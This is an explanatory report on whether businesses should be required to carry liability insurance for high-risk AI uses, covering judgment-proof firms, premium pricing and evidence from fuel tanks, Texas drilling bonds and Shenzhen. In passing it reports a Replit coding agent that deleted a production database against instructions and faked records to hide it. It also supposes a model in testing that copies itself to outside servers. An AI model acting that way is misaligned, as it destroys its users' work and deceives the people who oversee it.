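# Compulsory insurance for high-risk AI uses and none for low-risk ones

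## What is the proposal, and how does liability insurance work?

The proposal would classify uses of artificial intelligence by the harm they can do to outsiders and require businesses to hold liability insurance only for the dangerous ones. A business that used AI to write advertisements, for example, would not need it. Liability insurance pays what a policyholder legally owes to others. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sketched the idea on 30 November 2025 in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025).

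The host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether everyone who runs an AI application would need insurance, as drivers do, or whether some kinds of application would never need it. Dattani thought AI might divide in the same way as other products. Vendors sell most business software without insurance, and a customer whose program fails seldom gets more than a credit on the bill, while nearly everyone who owns a car or a house insures it, often because they must. He said the riskiest AI deployments, and those that create externalities (costs that fall on people with no part in the activity), "really should be insured", because they call for the extra protection of "a strong established balance sheet", meaning an insurer with the money to pay. His example of a harmless use was Labenz's own company, which helps media firms make commercials for small local businesses. He thought the risk there was manageable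 and needed no cover.

Dattani separated insurance from testing. In his view, almost every valuable use of AI needs an independent party to check that the system is secure, because a company testing its own product is not impartial. He would require insurance only for high-risk uses. On this view, a firm that uses AI to generate marketing copy could go without a policy, but an outsider would still examine how its system handles customers' data.

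Dattani offered the division as something one could imagine, not as a draft law. He said that risky uses should carry insurance, but not who would enforce this, what would count as risky or how much cover would be enough. Later in The Cognitive Revolution interview, he favoured policies that help a market in oversight to form and worried about rules onerous enough to crowd out start-ups. He also criticised SB 813, a Californian bill, because he thought that companies should have to take responsibility for the risks they create and that safe harbours grant too many exemptions from liability. Dattani later co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC. Its table of recommendations includes mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents but no duty to buy insurance. A mandate, meaning a legal rule that forbids an activity without a stated amount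 of insurance, therefore goes a step further than Dattani did, although his comparison with cars suggests one.

### AIUC's stake in the answer

AIUC sells both things Dattani recommended. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) describes it as a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as moving money or changing software with little human oversight. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, had been an early employee of the AI developer Anthropic. Dattani had led insurance work at the consultancy McKinsey and then served as chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Kvist told Goldman that insurance for AI agents would be a $500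 billion market by 2030, larger than cyber insurance, though a founder's forecast on launch day may be optimistic. By September 2026 the company had raised $40 million, according to the commentator Neely (2026) in *AIUC $40m*.

AIUC earns money in two ways. Companies that build AI agents pay it a yearly five- or six-figure fee for a certificate that their product meets AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, and they undergo new technical tests every quarter. Many of these companies also want insurance, which AIUC arranges. If almost every valuable use needed outside testing and the dangerous ones also needed insurance, nearly every AI company would be a potential customer for certification, and the riskiest would be potential customers for insurance too. Labenz told listeners that he had invested in the company. These financial interests don't refute the argument, and Dattani volunteered that some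 uses need no policy, which goes against his commercial interest. But they are a reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell the product.

### A claim from start to finish

To see what such a policy does, suppose a company that manages apartment blocks installs an AI agent to answer tenants' calls and send out repair crews. One night a tenant reports a smell of gas, and the agent files the call as routine. The gas explodes, wrecking the house next door and injuring its owner. She is a third party who never rented from the company or agreed to its use of AI.

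The company had bought a liability policy for the year at a price, or premium, of $25,000. The company had to pay the first $100,000 of any loss itself, an amount called the deductible. The insurer had promised to pay losses above that, up to a policy limit of $2 million.

Before the insurer has to pay for the explosion, the neighbour must show that the company owes her money. She sues, arguing that it was careless to leave emergency calls to a system that nobody had tested on emergencies. The company notifies its insurer, which appoints a claims adjuster to investigate the accident, work out whether the policy covers it and negotiate with the neighbour's lawyers. The insurer typically pays for the company's defence as well. The company may well blame the firm that built the agent, and the builder may answer that the company set the agent up badly or gave it too much access. Rosanes expects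 many such disputes. But the insurer Chubb warns in a guide for risk managers that a business may have to answer for harmful output because it authorised the system and relied on it, even where the vendor contributed to the failure. For example, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay after the airline's chatbot invented a refund policy.

Suppose the two sides settle for $1.5 million. The company pays the first $100,000 and the insurer pays the remaining $1.4 million. If a court awarded $5 million instead, the insurer would pay only its $2 million limit, and the company would owe the remaining $3 million. If the company did not have $3 million, it would be what lawyers call judgment-proof, and the neighbour would not receive the full award. If she lost the case, the insurer would pay only the company's lawyers, and she would get nothing. Liability insurance makes a victim more likely to collect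 the compensation she is legally owed, but when she is owed little, compulsory cover will not make up the rest of her loss.

All of this assumes that the policy covers the accident. Insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI, which are clauses that remove some kinds of loss from the cover. Since January 2026, Rosanes reports, a standard form has let American insurers exclude bodily injury and property damage caused by generative AI from ordinary commercial liability policies. A property manager with that clause would have a valid policy and a certificate to prove it, but quite possibly no cover for the gas call. Many other policies do not mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and Trout and colleagues put more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in that category as of March 2026. A law that required businesses to be insured, but did not specify that the policy must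 cover harm done by AI, could leave the neighbour no better off.

Liability cover also differs from first-party insurance, which pays for the policyholder's own losses. Trout and colleagues describe how a coding agent from the software company Replit, told to change nothing, deleted a production database and faked about 4,000 records to hide it. A business would need first-party cover for a loss like this. A mandate meant to protect outsiders would not obviously need to require such cover, because the business that chose the agent bears the loss.

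### What stands behind the promise to pay

An insurer can offer $2 million of cover for a $25,000 premium because it sells the same cover to many customers and expects few of them to claim. If one property manager in a hundred faces a claim like the neighbour's each year, and the insurer pays an average of $1.4 million per claim, the expected loss on each policy is a hundredth of that, or $14,000. The other $11,000 of the premium covers expenses, profit and the cost of holding capital against bad years. Across a thousand such policies, the insurer collects $25 million and expects to pay $14 million on ten claims.

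The arithmetic holds only if the accidents are mostly independent of one another. If all thousand companies use the same agent, and a faulty update makes it misfile gas calls everywhere at once, the insurer may face hundreds of claims in a month. Partly for this reason, insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers, which take a share of the risk in return for a share of the premium.

Customers create two further difficulties. The first is moral hazard, which means that people have less incentive to take care when somebody else bears the loss. Our property manager, knowing that the insurer will pay, may put off testing the agent. One purpose of the deductible is to leave the manager with part of the loss. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists other tools insurers have: they can make a safety standard a condition of cover, charge careful customers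 less, inspect them, and refuse to pay when a customer has broken the terms of the contract, for instance by acting recklessly.

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the keenest buyers. Suppose half the property managers are careful, with an expected loss of $4,000 a year, and half are careless, with an expected loss of $24,000. The average is still $14,000, and an insurer that cannot tell them apart still charges everyone $25,000. Many careful firms will find that too expensive and leave. If all of them do, the insurer must charge the careless ones about $35,000 to cover the same costs. A mandate would have the advantage of keeping the careful firms in the pool, but it would not help the insurer recognise them, and they would go on paying for their careless competitors.

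Dattani wanted testing for nearly everyone and insurance for some, and the test results can help insurers set prices. Trout and colleagues give the example of two voice agents that offer financial advice. They look alike from outside, but one has strong filters on what it can say and a human watching over it, and the other has neither. Testers can attack both and count the failures. Dattani argued in The Cognitive Revolution that insurers already know roughly what a data leak or a lawsuit costs, so they can use such test results in a pricing model where no history of losses exists. In a description of its business that Reinsurance News carried, AIUC promises better terms to safer systems. Nobody yet has a long record of claims involving AI agents to check how well test failures predict actual losses.

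AIUC plans for other insurers to pay the claims on its policies. Dattani said that it would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies backed by other insurers' capital. Lloyd's *Armilla AI* profiles a Canadian firm of the same type that deals only in AI liability. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's claim that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, which the insurers behind it would have to pay. Dattani's reason for using them was that a large insurer spreads its capital over many unrelated risks, which a specialist in AI cannot do.

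The arrangement also affects AIUC's conflict of interest. Labenz asked how the company would avoid the fate of the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose bonds they rated and gave high ratings to many bonds that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Kvist replied that a rating agency loses no money directly when it is wrong, whereas AIUC would. The insurers will pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies, so if losses are heavy it will earn little or nothing and may lose its backers. This answer is fair for insurance but weaker for certification alone, where the company being examined pays the fee and need not buy a policy. Under Dattani's division, most low-risk uses would be certified without insurance.

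### Who makes a business buy insurance?

Businesses buy liability insurance for different reasons, and people who say AI "needs" insurance often don't distinguish between them. One reason is that the law requires it. American states made employers insure against injuries to their workers in the early twentieth century, and federal law requires the operators of nuclear power plants to carry cover. Trout, who did the research before joining AIUC, proposes a similar mandate as a fallback for catastrophic AI risks. If AI companies fail to set up a mutual insurer of their own, governments could require them to carry cover and more or less force insurers to provide it. Trout's plan is for the companies that build the most powerful models, whereas Dattani was talking about particular uses of AI.

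More often, the other party to a contract requires the insurance. Banks make it a condition of their loans, and financiers will not lease an aircraft to an airline without adequate cover. Such terms can constrain as much as a statute. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew from terrorism risk and borrowers could no longer meet the conditions of their loans. Trout and colleagues recount that large construction projects stopped and airliners stayed on the ground until the government intervened. In Dattani's two examples, the law generally requires drivers to insure against injuring other people, while mortgage lenders usually require homeowners to insure their houses, to protect the lenders' own collateral.

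Other firms buy cover because it helps them sell. In February 2026 ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voice agents, announced that it was the first company with an active policy based on AIUC's certificate. Its agents had gone through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. No law required the purchase, and ElevenLabs presented it as a way to give large businesses the confidence to use its agents in critical work. The founder of another agent company had told Labenz that they wanted insurance, if only to show it to prospective customers.

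Contracts and salesmanship may therefore spread AI insurance widely without any mandate, and some of that cover will incidentally benefit strangers. But the lender and the corporate customer ask for the protection they themselves want, and they get it because they can refuse to do business without it. The woman next door to the apartment block has no deal with the company, so she can't demand cover, and she will probably first hear of its insurance after her house has been destroyed.

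## Why would harm to outsiders justify compulsory insurance?

A tenant of the apartment block who distrusts its automated emergency line can complain, ask for a lower rent or move out. The neighbour could in principle pay the company to keep a person on the night desk, but she would have to find out about the AI agent, trace everyone else at risk and persuade them to share the cost. Few people would try. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, would let developers and users divide liability between themselves by contract, except for harm to third parties, who have no contract in which to bargain.

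The neighbour cannot negotiate terms with the company before the explosion, but liability law lets her sue afterwards, and a company that expects to pay for her house has a reason to protect it. Liability law fails as a substitute for bargaining if the company cannot pay. The economic case for compulsory insurance rests mainly on that problem, so it is narrower than the idea that everything risky to outsiders should be insured.

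Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls harm to customers a product accident and harm to third parties a non-product accident. A user harmed by following an AI model's bad advice suffers a product accident. If a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes, the accident is a non-product one because the victims were not customers. Trout sees less room for insurers to reduce product accidents, because customers who expect a product to hurt them pay less for it or go elsewhere, so the seller loses money even if nobody sues. The Harvard economist Shavell (2005) went further in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concluding that requirements to hold assets or insurance tend to be socially undesirable when a firm's victims are its own customers.

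This assumes that customers know roughly how dangerous the product is. Trout reviews theoretical work in which firms take less care when customers can see less of a product's safety. Few tenants know whether software answers the emergency line, let alone how often it misfiles a call, so some product accidents involving AI may be much like harm to strangers. But a credible safety rating from an outside tester would address that ignorance more directly than a duty to insure. A rating would help the neighbour much less, because she isn't a customer and can't respond to it by refusing to buy the product.

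### A firm with $5 million to lose

Suppose a firm with $5 million in assets runs AI agents that control the valves at chemical depots. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that an agent's mistake releases a toxic cloud over a nearby town and does $100 million of harm. The firm could cut that chance to 0.2 per cent by running an independent shut-off system, which would cost $300,000 a year. The expected harm (probability times loss) would then fall from $1 million a year to $200,000, a saving to society of $800,000 a year before the cost of the system.

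The owners weigh different amounts. Assume first that the firm is strictly liable, meaning it owes damages for any harm it causes, however careful it was. It can lose at most its $5 million, so its expected liability is $50,000 a year without the shut-off system and $10,000 with it. The system would save the owners $40,000 but cost them $300,000, so they don't install it and the town remains exposed.

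*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) sets out the general version. People who might cause more harm than they can pay for act as if their liability stopped at the value of their assets. They take too little care, and they take up dangerous activities they should avoid. If our firm earns $700,000 a year before any of these costs, the owners will run it without the shut-off system, although it does $1 million of expected harm.

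The threat of a lawsuit can work on a firm with less than $100 million in assets. The shut-off system pays for itself once 0.8 per cent of the firm's assets exceeds $300,000, which happens at $37.5 million. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts treat the shut-off system as reasonable care, installing it frees the firm from liability, and the threshold falls to $30 million. Shavell found the same pattern in his model, where negligence gives stronger incentives, but they still fail when the injurer is poor enough.

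Our firm will not buy insurance voluntarily either. Full cover would cost $1 million a year even if the insurer had no expenses and made no profit, but it would spare the owners an expected loss of only $50,000. The other 95 per cent of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. In Shavell's model, an owner who dislikes risk may still buy cover if he has enough to lose, but an owner who is indifferent to risk never does. The argument for compulsion is therefore that the firms whose cover matters most to the town have the least reason to buy it.

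Now suppose the law requires the firm to carry full cover of $100 million, and insurers charge a premium equal to the loss they expect. If the insurer can check whether the shut-off system works, it charges $1 million without the system and $200,000 with it. If it cannot check, it charges the same either way.

| Who bears the cost | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with the precaution |
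|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Firm with no insurance | $50,000 | $310,000 |
| Firm with full cover, premium tied to the precaution | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Firm with full cover, flat premium | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 |

With the tied premium, the firm's costs match society's, so it installs the system. It also has the right incentive when deciding whether to operate at all. A business that earns $700,000 can pay $500,000 and stay open, while one that earns $400,000 should and will close.

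The flat premium gives the firm no reason to spend on safety. The insurer foresees this and charges every firm $1 million. Our firm earns only $700,000, so it shuts down. Shutting down is better for society than running without the precaution, but worse than running with it. A more profitable firm would pay the premium and keep running without the precaution.

A flat premium can even make a firm more dangerous. Suppose the shut-off system cost only $30,000. The uninsured firm would install it to save $40,000 in expected liability, but the fully insured firm would not, because its premium would stay the same. Shavell notes that the Soviet Union barred liability insurance, apparently because it feared this effect.

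So the case for a mandate as a safety measure depends heavily on what insurers can observe. Logue (1994), in *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem*, distinguishes two ways of tying a premium to care. An insurer can look at the customer's safety features or at its record of past losses. The record is nearly useless for rare disasters. Over ten years, our firm has about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record without the shut-off system and a 98 per cent chance with it, so a clean record is very weak evidence that the firm has the system, and the insurer has to inspect for it directly. Only field evidence can show whether insurers do this in practice.

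### When the firm can pay

A copywriting firm with $2 million in assets uses AI to draft advertisements. The worst claim it is likely to face is a $200,000 libel claim from a competitor. The competitor is an outsider who never agreed to the risk, so there is an externality here too, but the firm can pay for the harm. If the yearly chance of such a claim is 1 per cent, and a $1,000 check by a human editor cuts it to 0.2 per cent, the check saves $1,600 in expected harm. Because the firm would have to pay for all of that harm itself, it already has an incentive to pay for the check. Compulsory insurance would add the insurer's expenses to the firm's costs and, at a flat premium, would weaken that incentive.

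Dattani's remark that uses which create externalities should carry insurance therefore needs a second condition, that the harm could exceed what the firm can pay. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, made this point against a 2020 European Parliament resolution that proposed compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI. The European Commission's draft AI Act classed recruitment software as high-risk. Faure and Li accept that such software can threaten human dignity, but doubt that a claim over it would bankrupt an employer. In their example, a restaurant can probably pay if its robot waiter ruins a guest's dress, but may not be able to if the robot badly burns several guests. They see an argument for compulsory insurance only in the second case.

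The case for compulsory insurance therefore depends on the firm as well as the use. A freelance copywriter with $20,000 in savings is judgment-proof against the same $200,000 claim that the larger firm could pay easily. Trout finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof. A list of dangerous uses can only approximate the relevant measure, the size of the possible harm relative to the firm's assets.

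Companies can partly choose how large those assets are. LoPucki, in *The Essential Structure of Judgment*, describes businesses that split into one company that runs the operation and takes the risk of lawsuits, and another that owns the valuable property and leases it to the first. A rich company could do the same with its most dangerous AI agents. Che and Spier, in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, examine another method, in which a firm borrows heavily from lenders who would be repaid before accident victims if it went bankrupt. LoPucki thinks that large businesses of any type can make themselves judgment-proof. A reply, *Corporate Judgment Proofing*, disputes how often they do it and argues that the practice is unlikely ever to become a serious problem in the United States. If it did, courts or legislators could make the parent company liable, which is one of the remedies Shavell lists.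 Parent liability works best where the parent can control what its subsidiary does.

Trout offers further reasons for a mandate, which apply even to wealthy firms. Fierce competition may push developers to neglect safety research, and founders may be too optimistic about disasters that have never happened. A firm may also expect the government to rescue it. Premiums could correct some of this by making firms pay every year for the risk of a remote loss. But these reasons require more of the insurer than the basic argument does. To correct a founder's optimism, the insurer must judge the risk better than the founder, which is hard when neither has seen such an accident.

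Logue ended his article by asking, in a deliberately provocative way, whether the problem would disappear if everyone had to carry unlimited liability insurance without deductibles or exclusions. Victims would always collect what courts awarded them, and careful customers could not leave the insurance pool. But the copywriting firm would also have to pay for insurance it does not need.

### Paying victims and preventing harm

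Compulsory insurance aims to compensate victims and to prevent accidents, and a rule that achieves one may do little for the other. If our chemical firm buys full cover at a flat premium, the town receives its $100 million after an accident but suffers accidents as often as before. If a regulator instead orders the firm to install the shut-off system, accidents happen a fifth as often, but the victims of the next one have only $5 million to share.

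A government that mainly wants to pay victims could set up a public fund or make potential victims insure themselves, instead of requiring liability insurance. Several American states already require drivers to carry cover against being hit by somebody uninsured. Shavell thinks that insuring victims might be the best way to secure compensation where compulsory liability insurance would make injurers careless. The objection is that the neighbour would then pay for a danger that the property company created, and the company's costs would not reflect that danger.

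Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell cites a survey of the American tort system, which governs compensation for injuries, that found victims received only 42 per cent of what defendants paid. The rest went to lawyers and others. He suspects that legislators require insurance mainly so that victims get paid, but he thinks the best justification for such rules might be the incentives they create.

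The two aims also conflict over the terms of the policy. Suppose the chemical firm buys cover on condition that the shut-off system stays on, then switches it off to save money. If the insurer can refuse the claim, its customers have a strong reason to keep to the policy, but when it does refuse, the town gets almost nothing. In European motor insurance, as Faure and Li explain, the victim can claim directly from the insurer, which cannot refuse to pay the victim because the driver breached the policy. A similar rule for AI would protect the town. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the firm, but a firm with $5 million cannot repay $100 million. The insurer would therefore have to rely mostly on inspections and prices to make the firm take care before an accident.

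### Other ways to protect outsiders

Instead of requiring insurance, the law could bar firms with too few assets from dangerous work. Owners with their own money at stake have a reason to be careful, and a minimum-asset rule does not weaken that reason. But the rule keeps out some firms that do more good than harm. Our chemical firm, which earns $700,000 a year, could pay for both the shut-off system and a premium tied to it. A rule requiring $37.5 million in assets would close the firm unless it could raise the capital.

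Shavell formally compared compulsory insurance with minimum-asset rules. His model uses the common form of insurance requirement, in which a person's cover and remaining assets must together reach a stated sum. If insurers can observe how much care the person takes, the best requirement of this kind is always better than the best minimum-asset rule. If they cannot, either policy may be better.

One of his examples shows how compulsory insurance can reduce care. An accident causes harm of 100, and a precaution that costs 2.49 cuts its probability from 15 to 10 per cent. A person with assets of 50 takes the precaution because it reduces their expected loss by 2.50. Suppose the law then makes this person buy partial cover at a price that does not depend on care. An accident would still wipe out everything the person has left, but after the premium that is at most about 46. The precaution now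 saves at most 2.32, which is less than it costs, so the person stops taking it.

Some precautions reduce the size of an accident but not its probability. The chemical firm might let each agent control only half the valves, so that a mistake does $50 million of harm instead of $100 million. An uninsured owner gains nothing from this, since either accident bankrupts the firm. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, found that in this case people below a certain level of wealth take no care at all. It can then be best to exclude everyone who would be judgment-proof, whereas in Shavell's model it is always best to let some of them take part. Here too, insurance does better than a pure asset rule, provided that insurers can observe care.

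Faure and Li object less to compulsion than to making insurance the only way to comply. A firm might instead offer a bond or a bank guarantee, or put money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the obligation ends. European guidance on storing carbon dioxide underground accepts a range of such arrangements. BP had no insurance for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill but covered enormous losses from its own resources. Faure and Li warn that if the law accepted only insurance, insurers would in effect license AI, because any use they declined to cover would become illegal.

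That is a good reason to let rich firms prove in some other way that they can pay. This option would help our chemical firm less, because a bank asked to guarantee $100 million would want security, and the firm has only $5 million to offer. The firm could perhaps join a pool in which similar firms share their losses, as shipowners do, but a pool also has to find out how careful its members are.

A regulator could order the firm to install the shut-off system. This would secure the precaution whatever the firm's wealth, but it would not make the firm pay for the $200,000 of expected harm that remains each year. Shavell saw this as a general weakness of safety rules. If the business that earns $400,000 spends $300,000 on the system and expects to pay $10,000 in liability, its owners still make $90,000 and stay open. Society loses $100,000 a year, because the system and the remaining harm together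 cost $500,000.

The choice between insurance and regulation depends largely on who knows more about safety. Shavell's model assumes that the state cannot observe care, while insurers perhaps can. If government inspectors can examine an AI system as well as an insurer can, much of the advantage of insurance disappears. Weil and Arnold argue that prescriptive rules require officials to identify the right precautions early, which is hard in a field without settled practices, while liability leaves that decision to the companies. An insurer that ties its premium to precautions must also decide which ones work, but it has a reason to decide well because it loses money if it is wrong. The two approaches can be combined, and Shavell's 1986 paper suggests that this would probably work best.

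### Harm that nobody has to pay for

The calculations for the chemical firm assumed that courts would hold it liable for the whole $100 million. An insurer sets its price by what it expects to pay out, which can be much less than the harm. Weil and Arnold raised this problem in comments on the Californian draft, which suggested that encouraging insurance might lead companies to take account of public safety. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published the comments, though the two wrote in their own names. They argued that requiring insurance would not help if companies escape liability for the harm they do, which could happen through gaps in existing law, safe harbours, federal law that overrides state law, or failure to enforce the rules.

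If the townspeople could recover only a tenth of their losses, the premium for full cover would fall to $100,000 without the shut-off system and $20,000 with it. Installing the system would save the firm $80,000 but cost $300,000, so the firm would do without it. The town would be no safer, even though the firm was fully insured by an insurer that observed everything and priced it correctly. In this example, the firm would have to be liable for at least 37.5 per cent of the harm for the tied premium to make installing the system worthwhile.

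This objection is decisive against replacing liability with insurance, but not against using the two together. Weil and Arnold themselves want clear liability rules combined with incentives to insure. The objection does mean that a legislature cannot settle the matter by mandating insurance while the liability of AI companies remains uncertain.

Even if the law were clear, a firm under a negligence rule would owe nothing for accidents that happen despite reasonable care. If the shut-off system counts as reasonable care, the town bears the remaining $200,000 of expected harm a year, and the insurer has no reason to charge for it. Strict liability would make the firm pay for that harm.

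Other victims cannot tell whom to sue. Trout expects that courts would often struggle to hold developers responsible when many AI agents interact to cause harm, because nobody could establish which system caused it. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers whom nobody catches, two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. Compulsory insurance addresses the first problem but does little about the second, since an insurer pays only when somebody brings a claim against its customer. It also does little when a system causes a few dollars' worth of damage to each of a million people, none of whom finds it worthwhile to sue.

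Trout excludes intentional attacks and misuse from the argument because people cannot insure themselves against the consequences of their own crimes. A premium will not deter a fraudster who clones voices with AI, but a business that carelessly gave the fraudster access might owe damages that its policy would cover.

Faure and Li suggest that a guarantee fund may have to pay victims who can show that AI harmed them but not whose AI it was. No liability policy could help these victims. The fund would not make anyone more careful unless firms' contributions depended on their precautions, and whoever ran it would then need to inspect AI systems much as an insurer does.

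## Does compulsory insurance reduce harm, or only pay for it?

The chemical firm installed its shut-off system when the premium depended on it, but not when the premium was flat. Petrol stations in the American Midwest provided a real example of that comparison in the 1990s, and it is probably the clearest evidence that insurance can prevent accidents as well as pay for them. Evidence from other industries is more mixed, and some of it suggests that insurance makes people careless.

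### When the premium follows the risk

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, nearly all of which were bare steel before 1990. Steel rusts, and a slow leak can reach the groundwater and ruin neighbours' wells. Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to show that they could pay to clean up a leak and compensate third parties. Owners could do this by buying at least $1 million of private insurance or joining a state fund. The funds in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana charged a small fixed fee, typically $100 a tank each year, regardless of the tank's condition or material, and raised the rest of their money from a tax on petrol.

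By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

Private insurers based premiums on a tank's age, construction and leak history. In 2004 the insurer Zurich charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10 to 20 per cent. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) applied such prices to a station with three 25-year-old tanks. Bringing their replacement forward by a year would cost the owner roughly $2,700 and save about $3,300 in premiums. Under a state fund, the owner would bear the same cost and save nothing in premiums.

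Yin and colleagues then compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal standards forced owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's did. Yin and colleagues estimate the benefit at more than 3,000 leaks avoided over eight years, saving about $400 million in clean-up costs.

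That figure may be too high. Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so its leak rate had more room to fall. If the rate had fallen by the same proportion as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5, and the number of leaks avoided would be nearer 2,000. Michigan's actual rate still ended more than a quarter below that level. A more basic weakness is that only one state changed its policy, so something else that happened in Michigan could explain part of the difference. Yin and colleagues wanted others to repeat the analysis in the nine states that had since closed their funds.

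Yin and colleagues doubt that owners hid leaks to keep their premiums down, because the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day, and an owner could hardly sell or close a station without a soil test that would reveal the leak.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the other half from stations that closed. Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois did, but the ones it lost were leakier.

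Michigan's owners had to carry cover both before and after 1995, so the study measures the effect of pricing, not of a mandate. But it shows that a mandate may achieve little when every owner pays the same. In principle the state funds could refuse to pay for owners who ignored the technical standards, but the wish to pay for the damage weakened this incentive to prevent it. An official at the federal Environmental Protection Agency told the researchers that the funds did not necessarily refuse, because owners and legislators saw payment as an entitlement and refusing it would leave the petrol in the ground.

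Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?*, used the same programme to explain why other policies had achieved less than hoped. Small stations could escape fines by going bankrupt, and regulators lacked the staff to monitor every firm. Michigan kept public inspection alongside insurance, however. State inspectors checked 30 to 40 per cent of the tanks each year, about as many as in Illinois, and the insurers gave stations a financial reason to do more than the rules required.

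### Forcing firms to find cover

Texas is a better test of the effect of a mandate itself. A 2001 law required every oil and gas operator to have a bond, a third party's promise to pay up to a set amount if the operator does not. The bond's price depended on the operator's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Each operator had to comply when it renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose when the rule would apply to them. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used this timing to measure the law's effects.

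Many small firms left the industry. The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives the percentage of firms that left each year, by size, with years running from March to February:

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (bonds take effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
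| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

The drillers with the worst environmental records were among those that left. Other small firms stayed but transferred wells to new operators, and output from the smallest four-fifths of firms fell by about 5 per cent. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

Environmental harm also fell. When a driller goes out of business without sealing its wells, the state has to plug these "orphan" wells. Among departing firms, the number of orphan wells per lease fell by 65 per cent. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25 per cent, with almost no change among large firms. The number of blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well) per active drilling rig fell by 69 per cent. When Boomhower checked this last result against Louisiana, which had no such law, the estimated fall shrank to 51 per cent, with a margin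 of error so wide that the true figure could lie anywhere from about 5 to 97 per cent.

This is close to what the judgment-proof argument predicts. The rule changed the behaviour of firms too small to pay for their damage and had little effect on the others. Some of the departures may have been a loss to society, because guarantors have to cover their expenses and so charge more than the expected cost of the damage. But Boomhower suspects that much of the production that disappeared altogether had cost society more than it was worth.

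A bond differs from insurance in that the guarantor normally has the right to recover from the driller whatever it pays out, so the driller has more reason to be careful than an insured driller would. The Texas result therefore supports making firms prove that they can pay, as Faure and Li recommended, more strongly than it supports insurance in particular.

The rule did not solve the problem permanently either. By April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells, 37 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026). A campaigner told the outlet that companies were selling old wells to ever smaller firms, some of which never plugged them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman's *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* found that, across the United States, wells that earn little are especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenue,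 and that wells that change hands produce as much as others but are less likely to be plugged. A company could pass a risky AI system to a weaker firm in the same way unless the new operator had to show adequate cover for it.

An insurance mandate in Shenzhen, China, seems to have reduced environmental violations even among firms that didn't comply with it. The city required electroplating and circuit board factories, which use toxic chemicals, to buy pollution liability insurance. Cassidy, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, compared these factories with other industries and with a neighbouring city, neither of which had the mandate. They found 0.48 fewer violations per firm each year, a fall of 72 per cent, although only about half of the firms bought the insurance.

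The later journal version, *Pollution liability insurance and corporate environmental compliance in China* (2026), adds that violations fell among both insured and uninsured firms. It explains the decline by arguing that firms expected to buy cover eventually and wanted a clean record when an insurer set their premium. That is possible, but the factories may also have noticed that the authorities had singled out their industry. If so, the threat of enforcement caused some of the decline that the study attributes to premiums.

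### When cover makes people careless

In Shenzhen's electroplating and circuit board industry, Cassidy and colleagues found that insured firms committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones. They think moral hazard is a more likely cause than dirtier firms being more eager to buy insurance. The effect is small compared with the overall improvement of 0.48.

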